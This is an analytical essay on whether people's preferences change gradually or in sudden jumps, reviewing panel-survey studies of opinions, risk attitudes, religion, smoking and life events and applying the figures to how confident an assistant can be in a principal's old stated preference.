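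Their main case is support for legalising marijuana in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. The survey interviewed three panels, starting in 2006, 2008 and 2010, three times each. Out of a million simulations, 911 came within a distance of 0.005 of the real data. The direction of change was fairly consistent across these 911, with a median of 82% of changers moving towards legalisation, but the rate and strength of change varied widely. The good fits ranged from many people moving a little to a few people moving a long way. Most of their distances from the real data differed by less than 0.001, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer one end of that range to the other.

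An earlier draft, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Keskintürk 2024), seemed to give a more precise answer. It compared 2,100 combinations and found the best fit when 25% of people moved by 0.9 standard deviations. But it fixed the reliability at 0.91, while the published search let it vary between 0.6 and 1. The two versions also measure fit differently, so reliability may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, assuming a value for measurement error can easily make an answer look firmer than it is.

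The draft also gives the raw answers of 2,148 people. About three quarters gave the same answer in all three waves, 268 switched once towards legalisation, 119 switched once against it, and 146 switched and then switched back. In the simulations, a person's true position changes at most once, so switching back can come only from error. But many of Kuhn's Swiss voters went back and forth between two parties, which suggests that some of these returns may be real.

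Overall support for abortion hardly moved. In most of the simulations that best fit the data, either very few people changed their views or the changes were very small. When equal numbers moved in each direction, however, a few large changes or many small ones also fit the data, because they cancelled out in the total. A stable average therefore does not show that individuals kept the same views.

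A third case had many more waves: 213 people were asked 17 times over 34 weeks whether the American government should spend more on controlling immigration. No simulation came within 0.005 of these data, so the researchers had to accept a distance ten times larger. The 3,676 simulations that then qualified were scattered widely, without even the clear band of the marijuana case. The match was too loose to show much about how useful the extra waves were. It may have been loose because the simulations assumed the wrong kind of change.

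Each simulated person who changes takes a single step, and all the steps in a simulation are the same size, so the change is neither a random walk nor a redraw. Many people taking small steps has something in common with drift, and a few taking large steps has something in common with jumps, but the study does not test the two models against each other. Allowing steps of different sizes, or several steps per person, would probably widen the range of good fits further.

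### Finding the people who changed

An assistant would benefit more from knowing which people had changed. Keskintürk and colleagues tested whether panel surveys can identify them by simulating 1,000 panels for each of their three cases, where the true changers were known. They ranked people by change score and labelled the most extreme as changers, using the correct number of changers in each direction. Even with that advantage, this method identified only 43% of the true changers in the typical panel for the marijuana case, 36% for the abortion case and 61% for the immigration case. Half of the simulated people in the marijuana case had changed, so random labelling would also have found many of them. Across 360 other scenarios, the share identified ranged from 8% to 74%, and was higher with more waves and more reliable answers.

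The method judges each person separately. The researchers suggest that a model with distinct groups of changers and non-changers might do better, though they did not try one.

### Surveys that could separate the two

Keskintürk and colleagues recommend as many waves as possible. With only two, a researcher cannot tell whether a changed answer reflects a real shift or an error. In the running example, a reliability of 0.61 means that the error in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.6. The difference between one answer before a jump and one after it then has an error of about 2.3, nearly as large as a typical jump of 2.8. Averaging eight answers on each side reduces this error to 0.8, which makes the jump easy to see.

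Extra waves also help to separate jumps from differences in the rate of drift. Someone who jumps shows one large change between long stable periods, whereas someone who drifts quickly keeps moving from wave to wave. Researchers have to follow individuals to see this, because the average of many people who jump at different times changes smoothly.

The waves must also cover enough time. At the running example's hazard, only about 13 of the 213 people in the immigration study would have jumped during its 34 weeks. For a two-wave panel with a reliability of 0.61, the kurtosis peaks at only 3.7, when the waves are 3.3 years apart.

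Asking several questions about the same preference works better. If their errors are independent, averaging the answers divides the error variance by the number of questions. For waves six months apart, the effect is large:

| Questions averaged | Reliability of the average | Kurtosis of changes under jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 14 |
| Any number, no error | 1 | 61.5 |

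The errors may not be independent, though. A bad mood could shift all ten answers on the same day, and averaging would not remove that error. The questions should also use a scale with many points, so that a move from strong to mild support shows up as a change.

### Comparing the models directly

Aït-Sahalia's *Disentangling diffusion from jumps* (2004) shows that, given enough precise observations, Brownian motion can be separated perfectly from jumps, even when the jumps include infinitely many small ones. Ordinary jumps are easy to spot in frequent, precise observations because drift moves a preference so little between them. In the running example it moves about 0.05 in a day, so a jump of 2 would be unmistakable. But an error of 1.6 in each survey answer would swamp the daily drift, and that error does not shrink when people are surveyed more often.

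With less perfect data, researchers can compare how well each model predicts the answers. *Bayesian model selection for complex dynamic systems* (Mark, Metzner and colleagues, 2018) does this for quantities that change over time. The method assigns a probability to every possible value of the hidden quantity and updates these probabilities with each observation. Between observations, a gradual model spreads some of each value's probability to nearby values, as a Kalman filter does. An abrupt model gives every value at least a small probability, so the quantity can jump to any value in one step. Each model's score, called its evidence, is the probability it gave to the observed data, averaged over its unknown settings. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, so it scores badly unless it fits the data much better.

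They applied the method to British coal-mining disasters between 1852 and 1961. Most earlier analyses assumed that the accident rate was constant except for one abrupt fall. A model that also let the rate drift before and after the fall had twice the evidence, which supports combining drift and jumps only weakly, since it turns even odds into two to one. The likely date of the fall also depended on the model. The combined model put the most probability on 1896, when new safety rules came into force, while the simpler one favoured a date closer to the founding of the miners' federation several years earlier.

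The same method can estimate, as each observation arrives, the probability that earlier information has become useless. Mark and colleagues applied it to minute-by-minute prices of an American share fund. Over 1,246 trading days, they found 1,640 moments when that probability was at least 5%, many of them at times scheduled for economic announcements. Their software, bayesloop, is free. The method can follow only about three changing quantities at once.

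A formal comparison can also fail to favor either model. Neuroscientists have long debated whether brain activity before a decision rises gradually or in a single step. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a Bayesian comparison classed about half of the individual trials as gradual and half as steps, so the researchers had to rely on other evidence to argue that the activity was gradual.

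An assistant with a single principal has far less data than any of these studies. Suppose it compares the running example's random walk and jump models after one reply in April, with an error variance of 1:

| Reply in April | Density under drift | Density under jumps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.392 | 1.1 to 1 for jumps |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 1.1 to 1 for drift |
| −2 | 0.0006 | 0.0031 | 5.2 to 1 for jumps |

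Most replies would be close to 2 and would hardly change the assistant's credence in either model. Only a reply far from 2 could change it much, and such a reply may be a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is one in twenty, as before, a reply of −2 favours jumps over drift by only 1.4 to 1.

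## What studies show about how people's preferences change

An assistant with one absent principal has too few answers to estimate a drift rate or a hazard, so it has to take these numbers from research on other people. Drift and jumps look almost the same in survey answers, so most of this research cannot be used to tell them apart. But it shows how much of the variation in people's answers is noise, and roughly how many people change permanently.

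### Attitudes to risk

The largest body of data concerns willingness to take risks, which an assistant would need to know before choosing a pension fund. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 panels with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, and calculated 74,264 retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years. For propensity measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. For frequency measures, they say how often they do risky things such as drinking or gambling. For behavioural measures, they choose between lotteries or play a game, such as pumping up a simulated balloon.

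To separate noise from change, the researchers fitted a curve to the correlations:

r(t) = R(1 − c + c·sᵗ).

R is the reliability, c is the share of reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next.

The reliabilities are low enough to matter on the first day of an absence. Suppose that preferences across people have mean 0 and variance 4, as in the running example's redraw distribution, and that the principal answers a single question with 2. Part of the distance from the average is probably error, so the assistant's best estimate is 2R, with a variance of 4(1 − R):

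| Type of measure | Average reliability | Range across domains | Confidence in A on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) | 84% |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) | 83% |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) | 61% |

An assistant that watched its principal play one such game would learn very little about their taste for risk. Measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions.

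Retest correlations fell substantially as the interval between tests grew, but they fell less for behavioural measures because those correlations were already low. The length of the interval explained only 6.8% of the variation among the correlations. The domain explained 13.5% and the particular panel 18.8%, so the subject of an answer and the care taken in collecting it matter more than its age.

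If c is less than 1, the fitted curve levels off above zero, because some of the differences between people never change. Either drift around a personal baseline or jumps that redraw only the changeable part would produce this curve. In the jump model, the permanent part raises q, the chance that A is still right after a jump. If half of the variance were permanent and the January answer of 2 were exact, the principal would still have a 72% chance of preferring A after the other half was redrawn. The running example's 50% is therefore probably too low for attitudes to risk.

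Answers about propensity were more stable in middle-aged people than in the young or the old. Drinking, smoking and drug use followed the same pattern, but the stability of behavioural measures had no clear relation to age. An assistant should stop relying on a 20-year-old principal's answer sooner than on a 50-year-old's.

The assistant also shouldn't replace one kind of evidence with another. The average correlation between two different measures of risk preference was only 0.17, and poor reliability explained very little of the disagreement. If the principal said in January that they disliked financial risk, and the assistant later sees them take up rock climbing, the climbing is very weak evidence about whether the January answer still holds.

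### Opinions that return to where they were

Research on opinions has tested more directly whether change lasts. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two models of how people answer, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey's three-wave panels, each of which ran for four years. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed baseline and departs from it only temporarily. In the "active updating" model, each answer starts from the previous one and any change carries forward, as in a random walk.

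If people have fixed baselines, their first and second answers predict the third equally well. If changes last, the second answer predicts it better because it is more recent. For 75 of the 183 questions, about 40%, the second answer was not detectably better, and for most of the others it was only slightly better. An answer from four years ago was nearly as useful as one from two years ago, so an assistant that has both should usually average them instead of keeping only the newer one.

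In one example, 2,259 people said at each of three interviews whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If every change were temporary or a mistake, about half of the 257 would give the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, about 18 more than expected, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample showed a lasting change.

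That figure is about half what it should be. If 37 people had really changed their minds and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. A better estimate is 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample over two years, although with such small numbers the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%. The estimate would be higher if preferences drift. A preference that has recently drifted past indifference is still close to it and has a 29% chance of being back on its old side at the next interview, so it would take about 90 such crossings to produce the same 147 answers.

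Kiley and Vaisey estimated that less than 1% of people showed lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. Even if those figures are doubled, lasting change is much rarer than changed answers, so someone who gives a new answer to an old question has usually not changed their mind.

Among the exceptions, confidence in the executive branch of the federal government changed the most, but almost entirely in the 2008 to 2012 panel. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush during that period, so the same question came to refer to different people. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change while political leaders were shifting their own positions. So did some habits that have outside support, such as owning a gun or going to church.

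Among the 108 questions with any lasting change, the amount of change differed consistently by age on 22. On 14 of these, change was concentrated among the young, and for a few, including general political views, it disappeared after age 30. On the other eight, older people changed more. One of these asked whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people may not have to consider until later in life.

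Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) repeated the analysis with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, for a total of 536 cases. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. A model in which neither individuals nor the average changed fitted 83% of cases acceptably.

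This test can separate lasting change from temporary change, but not drift from jumps. The second answer would be a better guide than the first whether a few people jumped or many drifted. Vaisey and Kiley note that their method cannot measure how many people changed, and that it would underestimate change if people whose views change are more likely to drop out of the survey.

### Why longer studies find more change

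Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. He analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found strong support for the view that people keep changing throughout their lives. His model gives each person's views a starting point and a straight-line trend, plus yearly fluctuations.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the conflict comes mostly from the question each side asked. Both had sorted survey items into those with some lasting change and those with none. Lersch's model did better on 297 of his 428 measures, and the settled-dispositions model did better on 112. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some change on most of their items but emphasised how small it was. The changes Lersch found were small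 too, with people moving about 0.07 standard deviations on average in ten years.

The panels also differ in length. Lersch's ran for 3 to 36 years, while the General Social Survey's ran for 4. If 2% of people changed their minds each year, about 8% would have changed at least once after 4 years and 33% after 20. The shorter panel could easily miss change that is obvious in the longer one.

Active updating was not the best model for any of Lersch's measures. This is evidence against random walks in people's answers, but much weaker evidence against random walks in what they want. The model makes each answer depend only on the previous answer, so it treats reporting errors as if they lasted. A preference that drifts while the person reports it with some error would therefore fit the model badly.

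Edelmann and colleagues measured how much people change instead of only testing whether they do. They fitted Lersch's model to 609 questions from seven panels and divided the variation in answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70%, fluctuation and error for 22% to 37%, and lasting change within people for 3% to 8%. When fluctuation and error are excluded, lasting change made up 9.4% of the remaining variation for the median question and 26% at most. This share was among the lowest for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, and among the highest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders.

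A share of 9.4% can reflect a sizable change, because with three equally spaced interviews, the variance that a straight line explains is one sixth of the average squared change between the first and the last. The median share for the General Social Survey was 6.9%, which corresponds to a typical change over four years of about 0.64 standard deviations of the lasting differences between people. The true figure could be as low as 0.45, because the fitting method counts some fluctuation as change. Lersch's average of 0.07 may be so much smaller because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

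We can use these numbers to roughly check the running example, which assumes a drift rate of 1 per year or a hazard of 10% per year. If preferences have a variance of 4 across people, the median question in the General Social Survey implies a drift rate of 0.2 to 0.4 per year, or a hazard of 3% to 6% per year. At those rates, with an exact January answer and a margin of 2, confidence in A would take three and a half to seven years to fall to 95% under drift, and two to four years under jumps.

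Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot. They also assume that change follows a straight line, although people may jump from one stable position to another. More interviews would not solve this, because in a long panel a straight line accounts for an average of 60% of the variation whether it comes from a random walk or from a single jump at a random date. The rest counts as fluctuation, as does most of any change that later reverses.

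On more than 80% of the questions, lasting change was a smaller part of the total among Americans with a university degree than among those without one. For whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, the share was almost four times as high among non-graduates. Age, class and other differences could explain the gap, but it is another reason not to apply one rate to every principal.

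### Counting the people who changed for good

A Swiss study estimated directly how many people changed their minds and kept to the new view. In *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, Hill and Kriesi used complete answers from 669 people who were interviewed four times between December 1993 and autumn 1995 about policies to reduce pollution from cars. They assumed that each person belonged to one of three groups on each policy. Opinion holders stay on one side, though they may move between mild and strong support. Vacillating changers give an answer each time that is independent of their earlier ones. Durable changers switch sides exactly once, or start with no opinion and then form one.

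Answers alone don't show which group a person belongs to, since a vacillating person may give four consistent answers by luck. The model therefore estimates the size of each group from how often each pattern of answers occurs. Depending on the policy, the estimates were 37% to 58% for opinion holders, 39% to 58% for vacillating changers, and 2% to 8% for durable changers.

Dividing by the length of the study, about 1.8 years, gives a rough yearly rate. An assistant whose principal is known to hold a steady view should leave the vacillating group out of the calculation, and this roughly doubles the rate:

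| Policy | Durable changers | Yearly rate, everyone | Yearly rate, without vacillating changers | Switches before the second interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 8% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 59% |
| Carbon dioxide tax | 7% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 88% |
| Large petrol price rise | 8% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 75% |
| Electric vehicles | 4% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 73% |
| Car-free zones | 2% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 63% |
| Parking restrictions | 5% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 60% |

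These are rates of changing sides. In the running example, half of all jumps leave the principal on the same side, so a 10% hazard of jumping corresponds to a 5% rate of changing sides.

The last column suggests that the rates are too high. The second interview took place in spring 1994, only a few months after the first, so about a fifth of the switches should have happened by then if people changed at a steady pace. In the model, 59% to 88% of them had. Being interviewed may have made people think the issue through, an effect that Hill and Kriesi expected and allowed for. After the second interview, the rate for everyone falls to between 0.5% and 2.2% a year. Some of the durable changers also had no earlier opinion to abandon, including about 45% of those who switched early on the two price questions.

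The study doesn't show that these people jumped, because Hill and Kriesi didn't compare their model with one in which opinions drift. Their model allows a durable changer only one switch, and it fitted clearly better than a version without durable changers for every policy except car-free zones. But someone whose support slowly weakened into mild opposition would also look like a durable changer, and someone drifting back and forth around indifference would look like a vacillating one. The model also reproduced the two or three most common patterns of answers poorly, so its division into groups is only approximate.

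### A random walk that moved too many voters

Mathematical psychologists have tested a form of drift on voters. The model, which Falmagne, Regenwetter and Grofman proposed in 1997, describes a voter's preferences as a ranking of the candidates, with ties allowed. Pieces of information ("tokens") arrive at random moments during the campaign, and each can move a candidate up or down. The ranking changes in small steps. With three candidates there are only 13 possible rankings, so a voter's preferences can't keep drifting farther from where they started, as they could on an unbounded scale.

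*A stochastic model of preference change and its application to 1992 presidential election panel data* (Regenwetter, Falmagne and Grofman, 1999) tested the model on people interviewed more than once about the 1992 American election. The model fit their answers well, as did a rival model from another researcher. However, Hsu and colleagues, in *The tune in-and-out model*, found that both models underestimated how many people kept the same ranking from one poll to the next.

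Hsu and colleagues fixed the random walk model by adding a second kind of event. A "tune-out" token freezes a voter's ranking, so campaign news has no effect on it until a "tune-in" token arrives. The revised model successfully fit the same data.

The excess of unchanged rankings is consistent with preferences that jump, but also with some voters having made up their minds while others had not. The tune-out model is a compromise in which preferences drift only some of the time. This evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but it counts against a drift that affects everyone equally and never stops. If news drives the steps, an assistant should also expect a principal's preferences to drift faster during a campaign than in a quiet year.

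### What people remember about changing

Another approach is to ask people how they changed. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 American adults. Of those who had left their childhood religion, 46% said that no longer believing its teachings was an extremely or very important reason, and 38% said the same of having "just gradually drifted away". Respondents could give several reasons.

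Drifting away was more common among people who now have no religion (42%) than among those who had become Protestants (25%). People who joined another religion more often said they had felt called to a new faith (48%). Losing a religion therefore seems to be gradual more often than adopting one. But none of the listed reasons described a sudden break, so the survey can't show how many people left abruptly. Even a gradual loss of faith may end on a particular day, when someone stops calling themselves a Catholic.

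When people switch religion is clearer than how quickly they do. In the survey of 8,937 adults, 85% of those who had switched said they had done so by age 30. In a separate, larger Pew survey, 35% of American adults had moved away from the religion of their childhood. Together, these figures imply that about 5% of adults switched after 30, which is well under 1% a year when spread over decades. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the figures leave out people who left and came back, and moves between Protestant denominations.

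Smokers describe much more abrupt decisions. For *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation*, West and Sohal (2006) surveyed 918 smokers in England who had tried to stop and 996 people who had succeeded. HealthDay's *More Smokers Successfully Quit On a Whim* reports that in 48.6% of cases, the latest attempt began as soon as the person decided to make it. According to Cancer Research UK's *Stopping smoking suddenly can be key to success* (2006), 65% of these unplanned attempts lasted at least six months, compared with 45% of planned attempts.

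An earlier interview study, *To what extent do smokers plan quit attempts*, found that 51.6% of attempts were unplanned, which is almost the same proportion. The figure was 67.1% among ex-smokers and 36.7% among people who still smoked. The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that about half of smokers remember stopping without planning to, but both studies rely on the same kind of memory.

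What someone wants can change gradually even when they decide suddenly. West and Sohal suggest that tension builds up until a small trigger sets off an attempt to quit smoking. This resembles the models in which a drifting quantity crosses a threshold, as with the shoppers who tired of a snack. Many smokers want to stop for years before they try. If an assistant had asked its principal in January whether they wanted to smoke, the preference they reported might already have been changing, even if they later remembered a single moment of decision.

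Memory can distort all these accounts. A smoker who threw away a packet one evening and bought another the next morning may not remember that as an attempt to quit, while one who set a date and told friends probably would. If people forget unplanned attempts that failed, such attempts would look more successful than they were. This would also help explain why ex-smokers report so many more of them.

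Later beliefs can also change how people remember the past. In the Pew survey, 84% of people who remembered a mostly positive religious childhood still had the same religion, compared with 24% of those who remembered a negative one. Alper and colleagues note that bad experiences may have driven people away, but that people who left may also remember their childhood more negatively. A person's memory of how quickly they changed could be unreliable for the same reason. Repeated interviews avoid this problem because they record each view at the time, but they are usually too far apart to show whether a change took a day or a year.

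### Which pattern fits which preference

The evidence supports different starting assumptions for different kinds of preference:

| Preference | Pattern with the most support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | Noise around a personal baseline, with slow change underneath | Whether the slow change is drift or jumps |
| Political and moral opinions | Noise around a baseline, with roughly 1% to 5% of people changing sides each year | Whether those people moved gradually |
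| Confidence in a government or leader | Abrupt change when the office changes hands | How much opinions move between such changes |
| Ranking of candidates in a campaign | Small steps, with many people standing still | Whether rare jumps would fit as well |
| Religion | Mostly settled after 30, with many people leaving gradually | How many leave suddenly |
| Giving up smoking | Sudden decisions in about half of attempts | Whether the wish to stop was also sudden |

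Pure drift, in which everyone's preferences change all the time with no pull back towards a baseline, has little support in any of these areas. No study here shows a preference that stays exactly the same for years and then changes without warning. The strongest finding is about noise, which the simplest versions of both models leave out.

For an assistant, noise in the answers may matter more than the choice between the models. A single answer of 2 to a question with a reliability of 0.61 gives 84% confidence in A on the first day. With a hazard of 5% a year, which is within the range that the General Social Survey suggests, confidence falls to 77% after four years. If the assistant had asked two such questions on the first day, with independent errors and an average answer of 2, its confidence would have started at 94% and still been 86% after four years, higher than a single answer gives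 on the first day.

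## Using events in a person's life to judge whether an estimate still holds

A hazard of 5% a year is an average over people who married, lost a job or fell ill that year and people who lived much as before. If the assistant can find out which kind of year its principal has had, perhaps from a shared calendar or a mutual friend, it can replace the average with a better estimate without asking the principal anything.

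### A hazard that depends on events

Survival analysis has a standard way to let a hazard respond to events, called the proportional hazards model:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(βz(t)).

Here λ₀ is the background hazard, and z is 1 for some period after an event and 0 otherwise. The event multiplies the hazard by exp(β) during that period. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 per year, as in the running example, and a new job multiplies it by 50 for two weeks (β ≈ 3.9). The chance of a jump in those two weeks is then 17.5%, compared with 0.4% without the new job.

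When the effect is this brief, it is simpler to treat each event as a single moment of risk. If event i changes the preference with probability pᵢ, the survival curve is

S(t) = exp(−λ₀t) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Setting the background hazard to zero isolates the effect of events. If each event has a 17.5% chance of changing the preference, the survival curve for an assistant that sees every event stays at 100% until the first event, drops to 82.5%, and stays there until the second, when it drops to 68%. The length of the absence matters only because more events can happen in a longer one.

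An assistant that can't see events has to average over all the staircases its principal might be on. If events arrive at random at a rate of μ per year, the number in t years has a Poisson distribution, and the average is

Σₙ e^(−μt) (μt)ⁿ/n! · (1 − p)ⁿ = exp(−μpt).

This is the smooth exponential decline of the basic jump model, with a hazard of μp, or 0.35 per year when there are two events a year. The decline is gradual because the assistant doesn't know when events happen. An individual's preference need not fade gradually.

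Between these extremes, suppose the assistant would hear of 80% of events. The remaining 20% happen unseen at a rate of 0.4 per year, so they reduce survival over a year by a factor of exp(−0.07), or 0.93, and each event it does see reduces survival by a further factor of 0.825:

| What the assistant knows after one year | January preference survives | A still right (q = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot see events | 70% | 85% |
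| It would see 80% of events and saw none | 93% | 97% |
| It would see 80% and saw one | 77% | 88% |
| It would see 80% and saw two | 63% | 82% |

An assistant that can see events also needs to ask fewer questions. If asking is again as bad as acting on the wrong preference for 1% of a year, an assistant that can't see events should ask every four months. Its questions and mistakes together are then as bad as acting on the wrong preference for 22 days a year. An assistant that sees every event can ask only once after each one, which lowers that total to about seven days a year. It can skip that question if another check-in is due within six weeks.

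### When silence is evidence

Hearing no news of a person raises confidence in an old estimate only if the assistant would probably have heard about an event in their life. If it would see a share s of events, a year without news counts as only 1 − s of a year. With s at 0.8, five years without news weaken the estimate as much as one year in which the assistant could see no events. If the assistant has no source of news, s is zero, and the lack of news is no evidence that the estimate still holds.

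The figure of 93% also depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

| Assumption about a silent year | January preference survives |
|---|---|
| The assistant sees 80% of events, and only events change preferences | 93% |
| The events it misses are more serious, each with a 50% chance of changing the preference | 82% |
| Half of all changes happen without any event | 81% |
| There is an even chance that its source of news has stopped working | 74% |

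All four rows have the same overall hazard of 0.35 per year. In the second row, the events the assistant sees are correspondingly less serious. That case is realistic because a principal who is in hospital or going through a divorce may stop updating a calendar.

In the last row, the silence suggests that the source has failed. A working source would stay silent all year only 20% of the time, so after a silent year the chance that it still works drops from 50% to 17%. After two silent years it is 4%, and the preference has a 51% chance of having survived, almost the same as if the assistant had never had a source. The assistant should therefore check now and then that the source still works. Routine updates about unimportant matters would show this.

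### Events under drift

In the drift model, events raise the drift rate:

σ²(t) = σ₀² exp(βz(t)).

Suppose the principal's preference normally drifts at 0.2 per year, but at nine times that rate for three months after an event. Each event then adds 0.4 to the variance, as much as two quiet years. With two events a year, the average drift rate is 1 per year, as in the running example. If the January answer was exact and the effects of all n events have run their course, the variance is 0.2t + 0.4n. After one year, the chance that A is wrong is:

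| Events during the year | Drift, margin 2 | Drift, margin 0.2 | Jumps, any margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in a million | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 40% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 42% | 16% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 43% | 22% |

Under jumps, the first event lowers confidence in the old estimate the most, so the assistant has reason to ask right away. Under drift, confidence in a strong preference stays high after one event. With a margin of 2, confidence would take 7.4 years without events to fall to 95%, and each event shortens that time by two years. A preference with a margin of 0.2 is already so uncertain after a year without events that an event adds little uncertainty.

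### Ratings before and after 470 planned events

The figure of 17.5% comes from a study that Li and colleagues ran to make HorizonBench, their test of AI assistants, more realistic. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. In each survey they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences on a seven-point scale. In the next survey they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six again.

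The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way, and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The result depends heavily on how large a movement counts:

| Smallest movement counted | Share of events | Average number of the six ratings that moved | Average size of those movements |
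|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

These are shares of events, but an assistant needs the chance that an event changes one particular preference. At the three-point threshold, 17.5% of events met the definition, and they moved an average of 2.61 of the six ratings, so at least 7.6% of all ratings moved that far. The true share is higher because the definition excludes events that moved only one rating. If every other event had moved exactly one, the share would be 21%. The definition also excludes events that moved all six ratings, and the share could exceed 21% only if there were some of these.

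If the chance that an event changes a preference is 7.6% rather than 17.5%, the preference has an 86% chance of being unchanged after one year, as judged by an assistant that can't see events. For an assistant that would see 80% of events, the chance is 97% if it saw none that year and 90% if it saw one. Even these figures apply only to preferences that the principal would expect the event to affect, which may well exclude their taste in music if the event is a new job.

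The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues excluded events that people cancelled or delayed, and they don't report how often ratings moved by three points when no event took place. Some of the movement must be noise. Even if no preference changed, a random error in each rating with a standard deviation of 1.15 points would make about 18% of events meet the definition.

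However, noise of that size, equal for everyone, does not fit the rest of the table. It would move ratings by at least two points in about 70% of events and by at least four points in under 2%, whereas the observed figures are 45.7% and 6.6%. Preferences that occasionally jump would produce this mix of fewer moderate movements and more very large ones, but so would a group in which some people answer carefully and others carelessly. The researchers have released their data, so someone could compare the ratings after completed events with those after cancelled ones.

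The events were also not typical of life events in general, because people chose and planned them, which rules out sudden illness or redundancy. Participants completed them at a rate of about 13 a year each. If every event had a 7.6% chance of changing the same preference, only 37% of preferences would go a year without changing. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% to 5% of people who change sides on a political question each year, although everyday tastes may be less stable and different events affect different preferences. Some of the changes may have been temporary, since the ratings compared were only two weeks apart. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

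### Life transitions and political views

*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024), which had a comparison group, found that life events had far less effect. It used four long-running panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to measure how marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement affected 40 political outcomes, from views on immigration to trust in other people.

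His method, difference-in-differences, takes the average change among people who experienced the event and subtracts the average change among similar people who had not. If a whole country becomes more tolerant over five years, for example, the subtraction keeps that shift from being counted as an effect of marriage. The comparison accounted for age, sex, birth cohort, education and migration status.

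The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only seven of the 240 estimates exceeded 0.05. The main exception was entering the labour market, which moved some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and considerably reduced trust in other people. These larger effects were concentrated among people with little interest in politics and people who started work early. Those who started early may have been changing anyway because they were young.

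In a third of cases, a line fitted to one participant's answers to one question rose or fell by more than a quarter of the scale during the study. Much of that change may be noise, but a researcher who looked only at newlyweds, comparing their answers before and after the wedding, could easily have attributed the change to the wedding.

Keskintürk concludes that these transitions have no substantive influence on political orientations. An assistant should not infer that much, because, as he acknowledges, opposite movements cancel out in an average. The jump model predicts this cancellation. Suppose that marriage led 17.5% of people to redraw their view from the distribution across the whole population. If those who married had started at the population average, their average would not move. If they had started 0.1 away from it, their average would move by 0.0175, which is well within the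 range of effects he found.

The study is therefore good evidence that life events do not push most people the same way. An assistant whose principal marries should not shift its estimate towards the views of married people. The study does not show whether the assistant should become less sure of its old estimate. That would require comparing how well earlier answers predict later ones in people who did and did not marry. Keskintürk notes that events might make answers more or less variable without changing their average, but he did not test this.

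### Wishes about medical treatment

Doctors face the same problem as the assistant when a patient who can no longer speak has left instructions, known as an advance directive. Often, the serious illness that puts the directive into use might also have changed the patient's mind.

In one study, 401 people over 65 said at three annual interviews whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four situations of serious illness. Of these, 88 also had an interview about two weeks after a hospital stay. They wanted less treatment then than they had before, especially resuscitation and artificial feeding. By the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes had returned almost to what they were before the hospital stay.

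After a temporary change of this kind, confidence in the old answer falls and then recovers without any new information, a pattern that fits neither the staircase nor drift. If an event changes a preference with probability p, and a share r of such changes have since reversed, the old answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − r). With p at 17.5%, confidence drops to 82.5% after the event and rises to 96.5% once four fifths of the changes have reversed. For a choice that takes effect next year, the assistant would do better to wait before asking again, and it should not let an answer from the first weeks replace the one from January. But a decision about resuscitation may have to be made during those first weeks, when the old answer is least reliable.

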